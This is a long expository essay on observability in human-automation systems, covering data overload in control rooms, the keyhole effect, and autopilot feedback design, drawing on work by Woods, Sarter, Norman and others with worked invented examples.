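A computer display has no natural objects, so the designer has to create the groups. If the groups correspond to meaningful parts of the plant or the situation, the operator can learn a good deal at a glance. Otherwise, the operator sees only separate pieces of data, like the 327 shades. Adding marks to a screen can therefore make it less confusing. For example, a designer could draw valve X on a diagram of the path to reservoir H, with the actual flow beside the target flow and the alternative path next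 to it. The diagram would need more marks than the message "valve X is closed", but it would show most of the information in the table above at once.

Woods and colleagues mention a display of this kind for planning the evacuation of patients by air. Each patient has a mark, and together the marks form a pattern that shows the state of the whole schedule and where the bottlenecks are. The planner can still follow one patient's journey. A display with only a summary figure for the schedule would have fewer marks, but the planner would have to look elsewhere to find out which patients a delay affected.

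The argument is plausible, but its support comes from research on how people see ordinary scenes and from examples of good design. Woods and colleagues do not compare how operators perform with a dense, well-organized display and with a sparse one. They also admit that organizing the data requires a model of the process, which may be wrong for the situation. Engineers can use physical laws to predict how a heat exchanger will behave, but nobody can predict a civil war that way. When the data are uncertain and the stakes are high, experts tend to go back to the raw data.

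### Where the usual remedies break down

Most attempts to reduce data overload rely on deciding in advance which data are important. Woods and colleagues call these attempts finesses because they work around the fact that the importance of data depends on context, without dealing with it. But they accept that such workarounds often keep the problem small enough for experienced people to manage.

The simplest remedy for an overloaded display is to show less data, but an unusual case may depend on exactly what the designer removed. Woods and colleagues cite a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the critical piece of data is normally unimportant. They also cite Laurent Kabila, who unexpectedly became the leader of the Zairean rebels. Before 1997, a sensible filter would have discarded reports about his old ties to Ugandan and Rwandan leaders, which later helped to explain his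 rise. Moving data to secondary displays instead of deleting it creates a different problem, because people have to know which hidden page to open.

Fixed priority levels keep all the data but make some of it more prominent. To assign the levels, designers have to compare very different kinds of data on a single scale, and do so for the average situation. Users can still call up a low-priority item, but they must first suspect that it has become relevant, and its low priority makes that less likely.

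The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory considered a similar problem when developing the Apollo computer. When memory ran out, the computer could have dropped the waiting job with the lowest priority, but the laboratory rejected this because the computer might then ignore a job that was "low-priority but nonetheless crucial". Instead, the landing programs kept updating a record of which jobs to restart and from what point. This still relied on the programmers' foresight, but it took account of how far the computations had got, which a fixed ranking would not. The alarms suggest that ranking in advance can work when engineers understand a system well and let the ranking depend on its state. Having no priorities at all would surely be worse in a plant with hundreds of alarms.

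Search engines of the 1990s ranked documents by word statistics, such as how often a term appeared. Woods and colleagues object that words are a poor guide to meaning. "Ariane" is both a rocket and a person's name. Reports may also describe the same rocket as having "failed", "exploded" or "been destroyed". Users also could not see how the engine had calculated relevance, so many preferred to sort by date or source because they understood that order. Maps that place similar documents close together can also mislead, because squeezing many dimensions into two may put unrelated documents side by side, and users tend to assume that the closeness means something.

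The remaining remedy is to let a software agent decide what the user needs to see, but software can be overloaded by data just as people can. In the mid-1980s, developers connected diagnostic programs directly to the sensors of working systems. Until then, people had chosen the significant findings and entered them. The programs investigated every change in the full stream of data and quickly bogged down. Developers had to add a stage that compared each change with what a model of the process predicted and passed on only the unexpected ones, which is much the same help that people need.

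An agent also makes more work for the people it serves. They have to understand what it is doing, judge whether to trust it and respond to its messages, often when they are busiest. The main objection in Woods and colleagues' shorter paper is that every agent depends on a model of how context affects what is important. That model can only be approximate in any realistic setting, so the agent may fail in situations its designers did not consider.

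### Language models that summarize alerts

Woods and colleagues published a journal version of the argument in 2002, long before language models could summarize a night's alerts. Their evidence about agents came from cockpit automation and early diagnostic programs, so it cannot show how well a current model would do this.

Some of their objections have clearly weakened. A language model interprets a word from the surrounding text, so it can usually distinguish Ariane the rocket from Ariane the person, and can recognize that "failed" and "exploded" may refer to one event. It can read a message about valve X together with the other alarms, the operating procedure and the shift log. In 1998, the authors wrote that people were the only cognitive system they knew of that could pick out what was interesting when that depended on context. An argument against software agents can no longer safely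 assume this.

But a model can use only the context it receives. Suppose a maintenance crew has closed the alternative path to reservoir H and told the operator by telephone. A summary based on the logs might reasonably treat valve X as a minor fault. The operator can connect the fault with the closed path if the summary mentions it, but nothing on the page will prompt her to do so if the summary leaves it out.

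Omissions from an alert summary are harder to catch than false statements. A reader can check a doubtful statement against the original alert, but to find an omission she has to read the alerts that the summary was supposed to spare her. A high average score is therefore only limited reassurance. If a tool keeps 99 of every 100 important items, but the items it drops are mostly ones that seldom matter, its failures will be concentrated in unusual incidents, when operators need help most.

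A summary should be compared with what real operators manage to read, though, not with what a perfect reader would. Someone facing 500 alerts at the end of a shift will skip many of them, and a summary that misses a few important items may still leave that person better informed. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens, and Woods and colleagues provide useful criteria for designing them. A remedy for overload should widen the range of explanations people consider, draw their attention to important data they did not know to look for, and help them keep track of conflicts and uncertainty.

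An experiment could give operators incidents in which a late report overturns an earlier one, two sources disagree, or a normally trivial reading is decisive. Some operators would see only the alerts, and others would also see a summary. The researchers would then count what each group noticed, including things the summary left out. Scoring the summary alone would not show whether a fluent summary makes people stop looking too soon.

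The shorter paper also proposes roles for software in which a mistake does less damage. A program can arrange documents by source, date and length, and leave the user to judge which are relevant. If the user marks a report as "conflicting", the program can reorganize the rest around that label. It can also act as a critic, suggesting explanations the user has not considered or data the user has not examined. A language model could do all of this while the original alerts stay in view. A bad suggestion would then waste some of the operator's time, but would not remove anything she might need.

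## What is the keyhole effect, and when does it hide changes?

The keyhole effect is the difficulty of knowing where to look when a small screen shows only a fraction of a large set of displays. In a large plant, for example, alerts share a computer system with hundreds of pages of other data, and an operator's screens show only a few pages at a time. She can go back to an original alert only if she knows where to find it. David Woods described the effect in 1984, and *Behind Human Error*, by Woods and colleagues, lists it among the classic flaws in how people and computers work together.

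### How people normally know where to look

Human vision is sharp only near the center of gaze, but peripheral vision is sensitive to movement, and hearing picks up events in every direction. In the Air Force report, Woods and colleagues call peripheral vision and hearing orienting systems because they pick up something potentially interesting, which the person then turns to examine. When a child steps off the curb, the movement draws a driver's eyes without her planning to look.

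What people know also affects where they look. In his 1984 review of visual search studies, Woods wrote that people tend to look at "informative" areas of a scene, and that what is informative depends on the viewer as well as the scene. People therefore look mostly where they expect to learn something, while the orienting systems monitor the rest of the scene.

Woods and Watts suggested a thought experiment in 1997 to show how much this second kind of guidance matters. A person wears goggles that block peripheral vision and leave a view only a few degrees wide. The wearer could still see any object clearly by facing it, but would have to remember where the furniture was to cross a room, and would see an approaching ball only if they happened to be facing it.

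Perceptual scientists have run a version of this experiment, in which people view a scene through a small movable opening and find various visual tasks difficult. Woods and colleagues take this difficulty as a sign of how much the orienting systems usually contribute. The scientists had other purposes, however, and their results don't show how often an operator would miss a change. An operator has some advantages over the person in goggles, since she may have several screens and an audible alarm. She also has one disadvantage. When one page replaces another on a screen, she can't see how the two are related unless a designer has made the display show it, whereas a person who moves an opening across a scene knows which way she moved it.

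In older control rooms, each gauge and warning light had its own place on the wall, so an operator reading one gauge might see a light come on three panels away. When designers put the same readings on pages that share a screen, she can't see a change on a closed page. To find it, she has to suspect that something has changed, remember which page would show it, and work out how to open that page. Woods and colleagues describe this as a deliberate and effortful process that relies heavily on memory.

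### Which changes stay hidden

The keyhole effect hides a change when it appears only on pages that aren't open, no alarm signals it, and the operator has no other reason to look. If the change lasts, someone will see it when they next open the page, and the harm depends on whether they do so in time.

Many of the changes that pilots missed were visible. The flight mode annunciations were always on the main display, so the pilots' trouble was with noticing and understanding them. The keyhole effect is more likely to hide changes on the control display unit, which spreads its data over many pages. The crew that forgot to update its cruise altitude had left the old number in that unit.

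The Apollo 13 accident in 1970 also shows that the keyhole effect does not explain every missed change. When an oxygen tank exploded, the controller responsible for it had the right page on his screen. According to Woods and colleagues, the page contained 54 changing numbers, and two of them changed abnormally. The tank's pressure went from 996 pounds per square inch to 1,008 and then to 19 in four seconds. Neither he nor anyone else watching noticed, and the team needed 54 minutes to realize what had happened. A bigger screen or a faster menu would not have helped, since the data was already in front of them.

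### The odds of seeing a change

Suppose a plant has 100 pages of data and an operator's screens show four at a time. Every 15 seconds, she replaces all four with another four chosen at random, and she never overlooks anything on an open page.

Each page has a 4 percent chance of being in any one view, so it appears on average once in 25 views, or every 375 seconds. If a change lasts for only two views, she has about an 8 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.96²). A change has to last for 17 views, or a little over four minutes, before she has an even chance of seeing it.

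Going through the pages in a fixed order would help only with longer changes. She would open every page once in 25 views, so she would always catch a change that lasted 375 seconds, which random selection would miss 36 percent of the time. Her chance of catching a change that lasted two views would still be 2 in 25, or 8 percent.

Real operators do much better because they know which equipment has been unreliable, what the maintenance crew is working on, and which readings should respond to something they have just done. Suppose that an expert can name ten pages that will show 80 percent of the important changes, and that she chooses the four pages for each view at random from those ten. Each of the ten then appears in 40 percent of her views, so she catches a change that lasts two views on one of them with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. Overall, she catches 51 percent of all important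 changes, but she never sees a change on the other 90 pages.

An overview uses part of the screen to show a little about everything. Suppose the expert gives up one of her four places to an overview with a mark for each of the 100 pages. A mark changes color when something on its page becomes abnormal, and she notices 60 percent of these color changes in time, whatever else she has open.

| How the operator uses her four places | Two-view changes caught on the 10 likely pages | Caught on the other 90 pages | All important changes caught |
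|---|---|---|---|
| Four pages chosen from all 100 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Four pages chosen from the likely 10 | 64% | 0% | 51% |
| Three pages from the likely 10, plus the overview | 80% | 60% | 76% |

Nearly half of the improvement comes from catching changes on the other 90 pages. She had no reason to look for these changes, and they are the kind that matter for the critical test of observability. The rest comes from catching more changes on the likely pages. The improvement depends heavily on the invented figure of 60 percent. If she noticed fewer than about 18 percent of the color changes, she would catch more by using the space for a fourth ordinary page. An operator who chose pages at random would benefit from the overview even if she noticed only 3 percent. An overview may therefore help less, on average, when people already know where to look.

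The designers also have to decide in advance what counts as abnormal, which is as hard here as when they set fixed alarm priorities.

### What it costs to move between pages

An operator who knows which page she wants still has to get there and make sense of it. *Visual Momentum Redux* (2012), a review article, credits Woods with introducing the idea of visual momentum in 1984. Visual momentum is the extent to which an interface helps people move between the activities involved in finding information. Designers can increase it between screens, within a screen, or within a single display. For example, they could draw reservoir H in the same place on the pages for path A and the alternative path, so that an operator who switched pages would have a fixed point from which to read the new one. When visual momentum is low, she has to work out what each page shows before she can use it.

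Woods and colleagues use a computer system that diagnosed faults automatically to show how the work of moving between displays can add up. The system displayed readings as numbers in several windows on one screen. A number turned red while the system was testing the component, and purple if the system diagnosed the component as abnormal. The color did not show what was wrong or whether it mattered. To find out, the user had to think of related data, remember where it was, go through menus to open it, find the right item on the new page, and then repeat this for the next piece of data. By the end, several windows might be open, and the user had to remember to close those no longer needed or risk missing a new event. This work tends to be heaviest when the equipment is malfunctioning and the user has the least time for it.

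*Effective View Navigation* (Furnas, 1997) gives some basic requirements for navigating a large body of information through small views. Any target must be only a few steps away, and users must be able to discover the route. Keeping routes short is fairly easy. If every page in a hierarchy leads to ten others, users can reach any of 1,000 pages in three steps. Making routes discoverable is harder, because a short label near the top has to suggest everything beneath it.

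Both ideas mainly help operators who already want to see a particular page. Checking a page takes less effort when moving between pages is easier, so operators may check more often. But an operator with no reason to suspect that something on a page has changed will probably leave it closed, however easy it is to open.

### What operators do about the keyhole

Studies of working control rooms suggest that operators avoid moving between pages when they can. *Site Visit #1*, an appendix to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002), describes a nuclear plant outside the United States with more than 1,100 displays. A senior operator told the researchers that most experienced operators opened a preferred set of displays at the start of a shift and usually left them up until they needed others.

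Operators at the plant made an estimated 20 to 25 display changes in 11 hours of normal running, or about one every half hour. On a busy shift they made 50 to 60, or one every 11 to 13 minutes. Even if each of 25 changes had brought up a different one, they would have seen only about 2 percent of the plant's 1,100 displays, so they clearly weren't monitoring the plant by sampling them. For anything outside the displays they chose, they presumably depended on alarms, which appeared on lit tiles and on separate alarm screens.

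Alarms can compensate for the keyhole effect as long as there are few of them. During startups and disturbances, the operators found one alarm list very difficult to use because they had to scroll through it, and it showed alarms in order of occurrence without grouping them by function or severity. They tended to use other alarm displays instead.

Some operators did not know, or had forgotten, that the computer could show certain kinds of information, a problem that more frequent checking could not solve. When troubleshooting, operators sometimes looked up a component's number on a paper diagram to find its page in the system. NRC noted that this took time and could delay their response to a fault. Operators also generally preferred to walk to a screen with a dedicated button for the page they wanted rather than use the menus on a nearer screen.

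NRC's account doesn't show how many changes operators missed. They may have left the same pages open because they had good judgment about which ones mattered. The paper diagrams and the walking are harder to explain that way, and they suggest that getting to a page was a real burden.

Randy Mumaw, who worked on the 747-400 eye-movement study, also observed nuclear operators with Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns. Their observations suggest that monitoring a plant in normal operation is busier than the common assumption Roth describes in *Finishing the Interface Design*, that it is placid, much like waiting for a rare signal. *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* covers two plants with different control room interfaces and reports strong similarities in what made monitoring difficult and in how operators made it easier. If the difficulties were much the same with different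 interfaces, the interfaces can't have caused all of them.

The team then studied a modern plant with more automation and more computer displays. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes how they observed 11 operators for about 88 hours. The operators actively kept their workload within what they could handle, and the results suggest that a computer-based control room requires them to know more about the interface. One would expect this from the keyhole effect, since operators have to learn where the data is as well as what it means.

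Physicians have responded to computer displays in a similar way. *Behind Human Error* describes an operating room system that brought patient data together on a computer display. Its users could rearrange the display, but they kept it in one fixed layout. They adjusted it at quiet times and developed set routines to avoid getting lost in the menus. Woods and colleagues found that users in other settings also turned flexible devices into workspaces where each kind of data had a permanent place. The users gave up flexibility that designers had presumably considered an advantage, and regained some of what the old wall of instruments had provided.

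### How well the proposed cures work

Moving data off a crowded page only adds to the pages that are out of view. The more promising solutions try to show more at once or make it easier to remember where things are.

Overviews have the clearest rationale. In *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays*, Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues (2010) describe monitoring the overview as the main way operators of industrial processes keep track of conditions. But there is little evidence that overviews improve performance. In *Measuring nuclear control room operators’ performance in the context of overview displays*, Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald found little documentation of the effects of overviews and ran two studies, each with a different overview. They say earlier work concentrated on design and seldom collected data to test the designers' assumptions.

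Fernandes and colleagues also cite a less encouraging 2018 assessment by Kortschot and colleagues, who concluded that large overview screens in nuclear control rooms might not have the expected effects on communication, diagnosis, or operators' understanding of the plant's state. Kortschot and colleagues thought that what an overview contains matters more than how it is set up.

The invented example suggests one possible reason. Experienced crews already have open the pages they are most likely to need, and they have alarms for many of the others. An overview that repeats this information takes up space and adds little. A test would also have to include changes the crew had no reason to expect, since an overview can help most with those. A trial may therefore have disappointing results because of what the overview showed or which events the researchers chose, even if the keyhole effect is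 real.

Computer displays can also help operators. In *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, Roth and O'Hara (2002) studied a conventional nuclear control room after computer-based systems were added, and found that the new displays supported the crews and reduced their workload. A computer can show related readings together, so an operator doesn't have to walk along a wall of instruments to compare them. But the room still had conventional equipment, so the result may not apply where operators see the plant only through screens.

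Zooming lets a user shrink all the pages to fit on the screen and then enlarge one part. In the invented plant, fitting 100 pages into the space of four would shrink each page to a fifth of its height and width, so a digit 5 millimeters tall would become 1 millimeter tall. The operator could still see a large patch change color, but probably couldn't read a number. Once she zoomed in far enough to read it, most of the other pages would be out of view again. Zooming should therefore be more useful for finding a page than for noticing that one has changed.

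Larger screens help with some tasks. *Women Take a Wider View* (Czerwinski, Tan and Robertson, 2002) found that a wide field of view on a large display helped both men and women find their way around virtual environments, and narrowed the gap between them. Of the large-display experiments, this one comes closest to lifting a restriction on people's field of view, because they could see more of their surroundings at once. *The Effects of Curving Large, High-Resolution Displays on User Performance* (Shupp, 2006) notes that earlier research had found benefits from placing several monitors side by side, but that few researchers had tested much larger displays, such as the 24 monitors used in Shupp's study.

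Tan, Gergle and colleagues (2006), in *Physically Large Displays Improve Performance on Spatial Tasks*, compared a wall display with a desktop monitor, adjusting the viewing distance so that both filled the same angle of the viewer's vision. People did better on spatial tasks with the wall display. Because the visual angle was the same, the improvement can't be due to a wider keyhole.

None of these tasks is much like noticing, while working on something else, that a pump has stopped. A larger screen alone would also help only a little. If the operator who picks pages at random could see eight pages instead of four, her chance of catching a two-view change would rise from 8 to 15 percent. She would need to see about 30 of the 100 pages at once to have an even chance.

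In *The Large-Display User Experience*, Robertson, Czerwinski and colleagues (2005) report that as screens grow, people take longer to reach icons and windows, and new windows and messages appear in unexpected places. A busy operator may miss a message at the far end of a wide display, even though it is in view, unless it is designed to be noticed in her peripheral vision.

Permanent positions for data have the most support from operators' choices, though these are weaker evidence than an experiment. Operators can learn where to look, and a familiar layout makes an unusual reading stand out. But which data should have a permanent place depends on what the plant is doing. Davey, Tonello and Rivera, in *Control Room Monitoring of Process Conditions*, report that staff at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada, as at most plants of the same design, adopted a standard set of displays for steady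 running at full power. Experience showed that this set could be improved, and the staff had no standard set for outages, when the plant is shut down for maintenance and operators need to monitor different things.

An organization can also add people instead of screens. In NASA's mission control for the Space Shuttle, each specialist or small team watched one part of the data and reported to supervisors, who combined the reports. Woods and colleagues call this the most notable success of the approach. Each specialist had far fewer displays to learn and could know them well. The supervisors still had a kind of keyhole, because they depended on the specialists to recognize what was worth reporting.

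## What must feedback show for automation to be observable?

Designers have to decide what feedback shows as well as where it appears, since pilots overlooked mode annunciations that were always in view. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, suggests one reason designers often neglect what feedback shows. An autopilot can fly an aircraft without showing the crew anything, so a designer whose job is to automate a function can consider it finished as soon as the device works.

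### Automation that compensates silently

In February 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot kept correcting the turn until it had no more control to apply. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, and it suffered severe damage.

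Norman compares this with an incident that an airline captain reported to NASA in 1987. Shortly after the aircraft leveled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was falling, even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the pilots disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

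In both cases, the crew technically had the information, because the autopilot moved the pilots' own controls and anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel creep to one side. Norman describes data availability here, though he doesn't use the term. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer had read the report of the original incident but still didn't notice the wheel's position.

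Norman concluded that people were blaming "overautomation" for problems caused by a lack of feedback. To show that a lack of feedback can cause problems even without automation, he describes a commuter aircraft that crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979, killing the captain. The first officer told the captain that they were too low and got no answer. But the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered such calls, so the first officer did not realize that the captain was incapacitated. In an earlier United Airlines study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during simulated approaches. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

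Norman then asks readers to imagine a captain who hands the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. Either way, the captain is no longer flying. But a first officer would probably remark that he was having to correct more and more, and the crew would start looking for the reason. In a good crew, ordinary conversation provides much of the feedback that an autopilot does not.

The comparison may be too generous to people. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes another simulated fuel leak, this time with a human first officer flying. The crew suspected a faulty gauge, so the captain asked him, "Are you having any trouble?" He said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. When they watched a recording afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling poorly.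 He had been too busy keeping it level to follow the discussion, and he assumed the others knew about the leak. Because he was managing to keep the aircraft level, he did not think he was having trouble. People can evidently compensate silently too, although a more specific question would probably have revealed the problem.

The amount of automation also matters more than Norman's title suggests. A pilot who flies by hand can feel how hard the aircraft is to hold level, and an autopilot removes that feedback unless its designers replace it. He mentions a similar loss in paper mills, where operators had once walked the floor, hearing and smelling the process, but now watched it from a soundproof glass room. He thought the autopilots of his time had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence, because they could take over the work but could not handle every abnormality or report what they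 were doing. He wanted designers to make them either more intelligent or less so, and he accepted that removing some automation could be a remedy.

### Transitions, the future and patterns

A mode annunciation names the current mode. The pilot has to remember which mode came before it and work out what the aircraft will do next. Woods and Sarter doubt that minor improvements to these short texts would help much, and they call for new kinds of display with three properties:

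- **Transition-oriented:** the display gives better feedback about events and changes, as well as the resulting state.
- **Future-oriented:** it shows what should happen next, and when.
- **Pattern-based:** pilots can pick up a possible abnormality at a glance, without having to read separate items and combine them.

Their best existing example is the moving map, which shows the aircraft's position in relation to its programmed route. Suppose an aircraft stays on a fixed heading when it should be following the route, as probably happened to Korean Air Lines flight 007. The mode text would correctly show the same mode for hours. On a map, the pilot could see the aircraft drifting farther from its route, and could also see the turns it was going to miss.

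A map is less useful for showing transitions. A map alone may not reveal a mode change that will matter later, because the aircraft leaves the line only after the wrong mode has taken effect. It also shows only the horizontal part of the flight, while many of the surprises pilots reported involved climbs and descents. Woods and Sarter think pilots probably need some form of vertical profile display, which shows the flight path from the side. They warn that it is much harder to design, because the problem has four dimensions, including time. At Bangalore, such a display might have shown that OPEN DESCENT would take the aircraft below the glidepath while it was still close to the proper profile.

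Klein and colleagues ask for much the same thing, though they acknowledge that it contradicts the advice developers sometimes hear to build systems that people barely notice. They also want each partner in a task to show when it has finished or abandoned a stage, and they find that software agents sometimes fail to do this. If an agent abandons a task without showing it, its users will probably assume that it is still working.

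One of their examples, from a simulator study by Sarter and Woods (2000), shows how poor the feedback can be. A pilot has programmed an approach to runway 24L, including several altitude limits. Air traffic control then changes the runway to 24R. When the pilot enters the new runway, the automation deletes the altitude limits, although they still apply. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did notice, 12 were too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

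A transition-oriented display could have signaled that the limits were gone. A future-oriented one could have drawn the new descent path, and if it had also kept the old limits in view, the pilot could have seen that the path violated them. Keeping the old limits in view is the most demanding of these, because the display would need to preserve limits the pilot still intended to follow after the automation had discarded them.

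### Comparing events with expectations

Woods and colleagues argue in the Air Force report that people respond to contrasts more than to absolute levels. A display can therefore help by comparing each reading with a reference and marking the readings that differ from it. The controller who missed the drop in tank pressure during the Apollo 13 accident had to make this comparison himself.

The reference can be what the plan requires, what is typical, or what someone expects in the present situation. The choice affects what stands out. If a pump stops on schedule, it departs from the last hour's readings but not from the plan. If it keeps running when it should have stopped, the readings stay steady, and only a comparison with the plan reveals the problem.

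According to Woods and colleagues, people may also notice when an expected change does not happen. The pilots took minutes to notice the missing glideslope, which suggests that this ability is unreliable. Designers can rely on it less by giving the expected event a visible place on the display, so that its absence leaves a gap.

In 1991, Scott Potter and David Woods proposed an event timeline as an alternative to the message list, in which a computer adds a line of text whenever something happens. Woods and colleagues later described the general approach as showing the flow of events at different levels of abstraction or comparing it with the expected flow. An event here is a change that happens over time and matters to the observer, so one event may account for several messages.

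An invented example shows the difference. Software starts refilling reservoir H and produces these messages:

| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Opening valve X |
| 10:00:05 | Valve X open |
| 10:00:10 | Pump started |
| 10:01:30 | Flow low |

The third and fourth messages are eighty seconds apart, but the list shows them as close together as the first and second, which are five seconds apart. An operator can work out the interval from the times, but only if she thinks to do it. The list also has no line for an expected event that did not happen, such as the flow reaching its target at 10:00:30.

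A timeline would space the messages by when they occurred, making the long interval visible. If it also marked expected events, the mark at 10:00:30 would remain unfilled, and the operator could see that something was wrong up to a minute before the "flow low" message. At a higher level of abstraction, the display could show the whole sequence as one event, "refilling reservoir H", which had started but was not progressing.

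Timelines have disadvantages too. The marks may overlap during a burst of alarms, and most of the space will be empty on a quiet night. A list is better for finding the exact wording of a message, so an operator might want a timeline to show that something is wrong and a list to supply the details.

### How much warning a comparison can give

The size of the benefit depends on how trouble develops. In another invented example, an autopilot's control effort is normally between 1 and 3, and its limit is 15. Effort rises at an increasing rate, from 2 to 4, 7 and 11 in readings taken at the end of minutes 1 to 4. It then rises at a steady 5 per minute and reaches the limit 48 seconds after the fourth reading.

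| Minute | Control effort | Outside normal range? | Forecast time to limit | Actual time to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | None yet | 228 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | 330 seconds | 168 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | 160 seconds | 108 seconds |
| 4 | 11 | Yes | 60 seconds | 48 seconds |

A display that marks departures from normal flags the reading at minute 2, which gives the crew 168 seconds before the autopilot reaches its limit. A fixed alarm set at 14 gives them 12 seconds, even if it monitors the effort continuously. In 12 seconds, a crew might take hold of the controls but would have little chance of working out what was wrong first.

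The comparison is somewhat unfair to alarms, because a fixed alarm set just above 3 would sound at least as early as the flag. Designers have a reason not to set it that low, since control effort may rise harmlessly in rough air and the alarm would keep sounding. A display of departures can allow for this by adjusting the normal range to the conditions. If the normal range in turbulence is 1 to 8, the display flags nothing until minute 4. The crew then has 48 seconds, which is much less than in calm air but still four times what the alarm at 14 provides.

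The forecasts in the table assume that effort will keep rising at the rate of the previous minute. Because the rise is speeding up, they all overestimate the time the crew has left, the first by a factor of nearly two. A future-oriented display can therefore mislead people if it shows a single figure as if it were certain. Showing how the forecasts change would be safer, since a drop from 330 seconds to 160 within a minute is a strong sign that the trouble is getting worse.

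### When more feedback distracts

One reasonable objection is that pilots already have too much to look at and listen to. Feedback about trouble also arrives when the crew is busiest. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents that interruptions contributed to. In some cases, pilots left out a critical checklist step after an air traffic controller interrupted them to ask for information.

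Woods and Sarter share much of this concern. They warn about voice alerts that sound in the wrong situations, frequent false alarms, and signals that distract a crew from a more serious task. They think a sound for every automatic trim adjustment would probably be excessive, because most adjustments are routine. Norman similarly criticizes instruments that each sound an alarm at a single threshold. He compares badly judged feedback to a "back-seat driver" who second-guesses everything.

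An early warning should not be loud. Suppose, using invented rates, that control effort leaves its normal range twice per flight for harmless reasons, and that the autopilot is in real trouble on one flight in 1,000. The display would then produce about 2,000 harmless flags for every important one. If each flag set off a horn, pilots would soon ignore it or silence it. A change of color on a gauge would bother them much less, but they might miss it.

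Woods and Sarter suggest that feedback should escalate gradually. In the control effort example, the gauge could change color at minute 2, the display could show the forecast more prominently at minute 3, and a sound could play at minute 4. The crew would hear nothing during minor departures but would still have 48 seconds after the sound.

They would also focus on a few conditions instead of reporting everything the automation does. The crew should know when the automation is having trouble handling the situation, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority, and when it is competing with another agent for control of part of the aircraft. The first two conditions applied to the China Airlines autopilot, and the third applied to MCAS and the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes.

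Designers may also respond to each incident by adding an indicator for it. After the fuel leak, they might add a light for unequal fuel in the tanks, and after the engine failure, another for unequal thrust. Woods and Sarter argue that such additions, though each seems sensible, together make more data available while making it harder for the crew to find what is relevant. They recommend looking for what incidents have in common. In both of these, the autopilot was exerting unusual control effort, so one good display of that effort could have helped with either.

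Woods and Sarter leave designers to find the right amount of feedback by building prototypes, rather than giving them a formula. Designers adjust how noticeable a signal is, when it appears and how much detail it gives, based on how well crews perform with it.

### Choosing the right expectations

A display that highlights departures from expected readings is only as reliable as those expectations, which Woods and colleagues concede can be difficult to compute. If the model that produces them is wrong, the display may highlight harmless readings and make a dangerous one look normal.

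In the Strasbourg accident, for example, the crew may have entered an angle while the automation was in vertical speed mode. If so, the autopilot flew exactly the descent rate it was set to fly, and a display comparing the actual rate with the selected one would have shown close agreement all the way down. To reveal the error, the display would have needed a reference from outside the autopilot, such as the published approach path. For the same reason, a display that used the same faulty sensor as MCAS could have shown the aircraft's nose too high and MCAS responding correctly.

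Recent history is an easier reference to compute, but a display that uses it can miss slow changes. Suppose a display compares control effort with its average over the last ten minutes and flags any difference greater than 1. If effort rises steadily by 0.1 a minute, the average lags only 0.5 behind it. Effort could climb from 2 to the limit of 15 in a little over two hours without being flagged. This limitation matters because the China Airlines engine lost power slowly.

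Norman suggests that an autopilot could signal when it was compensating more than usual, or at least more than when the crew first engaged it. The level at engagement is a fixed baseline, so even a slow change can be detected against it, and designers do not have to define what is usual. But the aircraft may already have been out of balance when the crew engaged the autopilot, and the compensation needed may change for ordinary reasons during a long flight.

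Norman points out that any competent programmer could write a monitor for increased control effort or for one particular kind of fuel loss. But the next incident will involve another system and a slightly different fault. To detect that tank 3 should not be emptying, a monitor has to track which tank the engines are using and work out what that implies for the others. To do this for every system on the aircraft, it would have to interpret all the control settings together. Norman wrote in 1989 that nobody knew how to solve this general problem. Software has become far more capable since then, but it can still use only the context it receives.

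Display designs do not transfer easily between settings. Woods and colleagues note that each new way of representing data is a custom creation for a particular setting. A vertical profile display that makes descents easy to follow would be no use to a nuclear operator, and her plant's designers would have to work out for themselves which events, relationships and contrasts matter there.

Designers can limit the harm from a wrong expectation by showing the expected range alongside the actual reading. In the control effort example, a gauge could show the expected range as a shaded band behind the needle. A pilot who had just flown into rough air could then see that the band was still set for calm conditions, and judge the flag accordingly. If the gauge showed only a warning color, she could not tell whether the autopilot was in trouble or the expected range was wrong for the weather.

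## How can observability be tested, and does improving it help?

To test whether one display makes an autopilot more observable than another, researchers have to let pilots fly with each and record what they notice. For example, they could compare a control wheel that creeps to one side with a gauge that seems better because it shows how hard the autopilot is working and marks the expected range. Woods and Sarter's critical test is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. They don't give an experimental procedure for it, so anyone who applies it has to work out the details.

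### Turning the critical test into an experiment

Participants need a task that keeps them busy, such as preparing for an approach, and an event they have no reason to look for. The briefing should not mention the event, and nothing the pilot has just done should lead to it. To test the gauge, the event could be a slow fuel leak from one wing while the autopilot holds the aircraft level. One group of pilots would fly with the gauge and another with only the control wheel. Both groups could see signs of the autopilot's extra effort, so the experiment would compare how well the two displays conveyed it.

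Suppose the autopilot can compensate for a problem for six minutes before the aircraft starts to roll. A pilot who reports the problem in the third minute must have learned of it from something in the cockpit, but one who reports it in the seventh may just have felt the roll. A researcher who recorded only whether pilots eventually noticed the problem would score both pilots the same.

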